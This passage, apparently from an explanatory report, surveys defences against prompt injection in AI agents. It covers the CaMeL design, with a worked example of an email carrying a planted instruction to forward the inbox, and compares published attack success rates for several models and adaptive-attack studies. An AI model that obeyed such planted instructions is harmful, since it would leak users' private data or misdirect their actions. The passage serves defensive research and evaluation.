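All the defences above try to stop a model from following malicious instructions. Restrictive system designs limit the damage when an attack succeeds anyway. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't change the program.

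Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of a dental appointment in the latest email and add it to the calendar.

1. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract a time, and creates a calendar entry.
2. The quarantined model reads the email, which also contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.
3. Even if the quarantined model is completely taken in, it can only return a value for the time. The program has no forwarding step, so nothing leaves the inbox.
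4. Before each tool call, the system checks where the data came from and whether policy allows that use of it.

The attacker can still make the assistant enter the wrong time. Step 4 exists because a value from an untrusted source can do more damage elsewhere, for example as the recipient of a payment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these checks with a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks whole categories of action. If the sandbox permits email, an injected message can still carry private data out. CaMeL can check each message separately, based on where its contents came from.

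*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: choosing the necessary tools in advance, marking untrusted text with special symbols, and repeating the user's request after that text. It describes the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL as "comparatively modest".

*INFUSE* reports less favourable results for two designs adapted to command-line agents. The first kept CaMeL's central idea, a policy based only on the user's request that nothing the agent reads can alter, but not its full two-model system. The second, Progent, restricts the agent's privileges. In nine of ten comparisons, the margin of error for the attack success rate overlapped with that of the undefended agent. Progent also reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models, while the CaMeL-style check reduced it less. The only added defence with a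 measurable security benefit was one built into the model.

The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, so it doesn't refute the AgentDojo result. The results may differ because AgentDojo's tools each do one narrow job, such as sending a payment, while a command line can do almost anything. A command-line policy that permits the user's task may therefore also permit the attacker's.

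*AgentArmor* (2025) points out that systems that fix a plan in advance can't handle tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in tool output. For example, an agent asked to install software by following the steps on a web page can't plan those steps before reading them. The user then has to approve the steps, do the job without the agent or relax the protection.

CaMeL also protects the actions a system takes more than the text it writes. If the user wants a summary, the quarantined model has to read the page and write the text, so a persona prompt could still put the summary in a pirate's voice or add a false recommendation. The application would still need a check on its answers. Removing return channels keeps private data from reaching an attacker, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is true either.

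### What developers and outside testers report

Anthropic publishes detailed figures for its recent models. It tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company behind the competitions. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

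Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. When Anthropic added a scan of the incoming text and a second check on risky actions, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports this result. The scenarios were Anthropic's own, and zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%.

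*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card more cautiously reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak that it would class as critical against the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

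According to OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The gap fits the concern that models are more vulnerable to attacks in retrieved text, but it may also reflect harder attacks in the indirect test. Neither figure measures resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) treats as a separate category with its own evaluations.

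The best figures for Google's Gemini 4 come from an outside evaluator, Gray Swan, whose Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models on 17 benchmarks, including prompt injection with up to 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Open-weight models did much worse, including Nvidia's Nemotron and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Moonshot's Kimi. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

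*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) separately tested models against an attacker with much more time. It used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and found that Argon was also the most robust target. Argon's resistance still fell from 87% to 66% as the attacker's budget grew.

| Model | Who ran the test | Attacker's effort | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
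| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | Up to 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan | Up to 15 attacks | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | Up to 15 attacks | 94.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | *Agent Swarms* researchers | 150 queries | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | *Agent Swarms* researchers | Maximum budget | 34% |

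The table isn't enough to rank Opus 5 against Gemini 4 Argon. Both had to withstand 15 attempts, but the attacks and scenarios may have differed, and a gap of 0.3 points would be small even in a single test. The two sets of results for Argon differ more than fivefold even where they are closest, depending on how hard the attacker tried.

Results for one model can vary even more between settings. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model control a screen.

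Attackers succeed more often when they can make more attempts. On an older Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the failure rate within 100 attempts would have been about 99%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

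Companies also measure different things, as VentureBeat found when it compared their spring 2026 documents. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark. Companies that test more settings with stronger attackers will tend to report worse numbers, so the company with the highest published rate may have tested most thoroughly.

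### Reading a low success rate

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have reason to want such defences to work.

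A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks shows that a defence stops those attacks, but not whether it would stop new ones written by someone who has studied it. The lists also become outdated quickly, because developers can train on published attacks, and their models then score well without becoming equally resistant to others. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks.

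The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the target's earlier replies and changes its approach. When they counted only its first attempt, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a test that stopped there would have passed every target.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with ample computing time and, in some tests, full access to the model. Someone who hides a line on a recipe page usually has neither, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is reasonably informative for an assistant that summarises random pages. It is much less informative for an agent that reads email and can make payments, because an attacker can email the agent every day and test messages on a copy of the same product, and needs to succeed only once.
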